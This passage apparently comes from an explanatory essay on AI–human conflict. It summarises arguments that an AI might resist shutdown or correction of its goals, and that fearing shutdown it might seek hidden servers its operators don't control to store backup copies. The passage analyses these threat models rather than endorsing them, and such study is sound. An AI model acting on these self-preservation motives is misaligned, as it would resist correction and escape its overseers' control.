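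Saklakov argues that if the AI would gain from taking control, people who understand this will try to shut it down first, so there is no stable peace. Their promise to leave the AI running would be hard to trust for the same reason as the AI's promise to share resources, since whoever controls the off-switch has power over the other side.

People might also want to correct an AI's goals, which would make it less likely to achieve its current ones. In Mohseni's model, even an AI with a satiable goal can have a reason to resist correction, and the better the correction works, the more the AI has to care about people to accept it. Such an AI might let people keep all their land but still refuse to let them change its goals. A satiable goal therefore gives less protection against conflict over control than against conflict over resources.

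Goldstein lists further possible causes of conflict that have little to do with an AI's need for resources. AI systems that make decisions very quickly could force people into hasty mistakes. People might attack AI because they fear losing their status, or political leaders might blame it for unemployment to distract voters. AI systems might rebel if people treated them as slaves.

Plentiful electricity and chips would weaken an AI's reason to take people's resources, but would do little to make it accept shutdown. A credible guarantee that people wouldn't switch it off would weaken its motive to resist them, but would do little to reduce its demand for resources. The two motives can reinforce each other, because an AI that feared shutdown would have a reason to seek computers its operators didn't control. It might need only a few hidden servers to store a backup copy, but far more to defend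 itself against everyone who wanted to shut it down.
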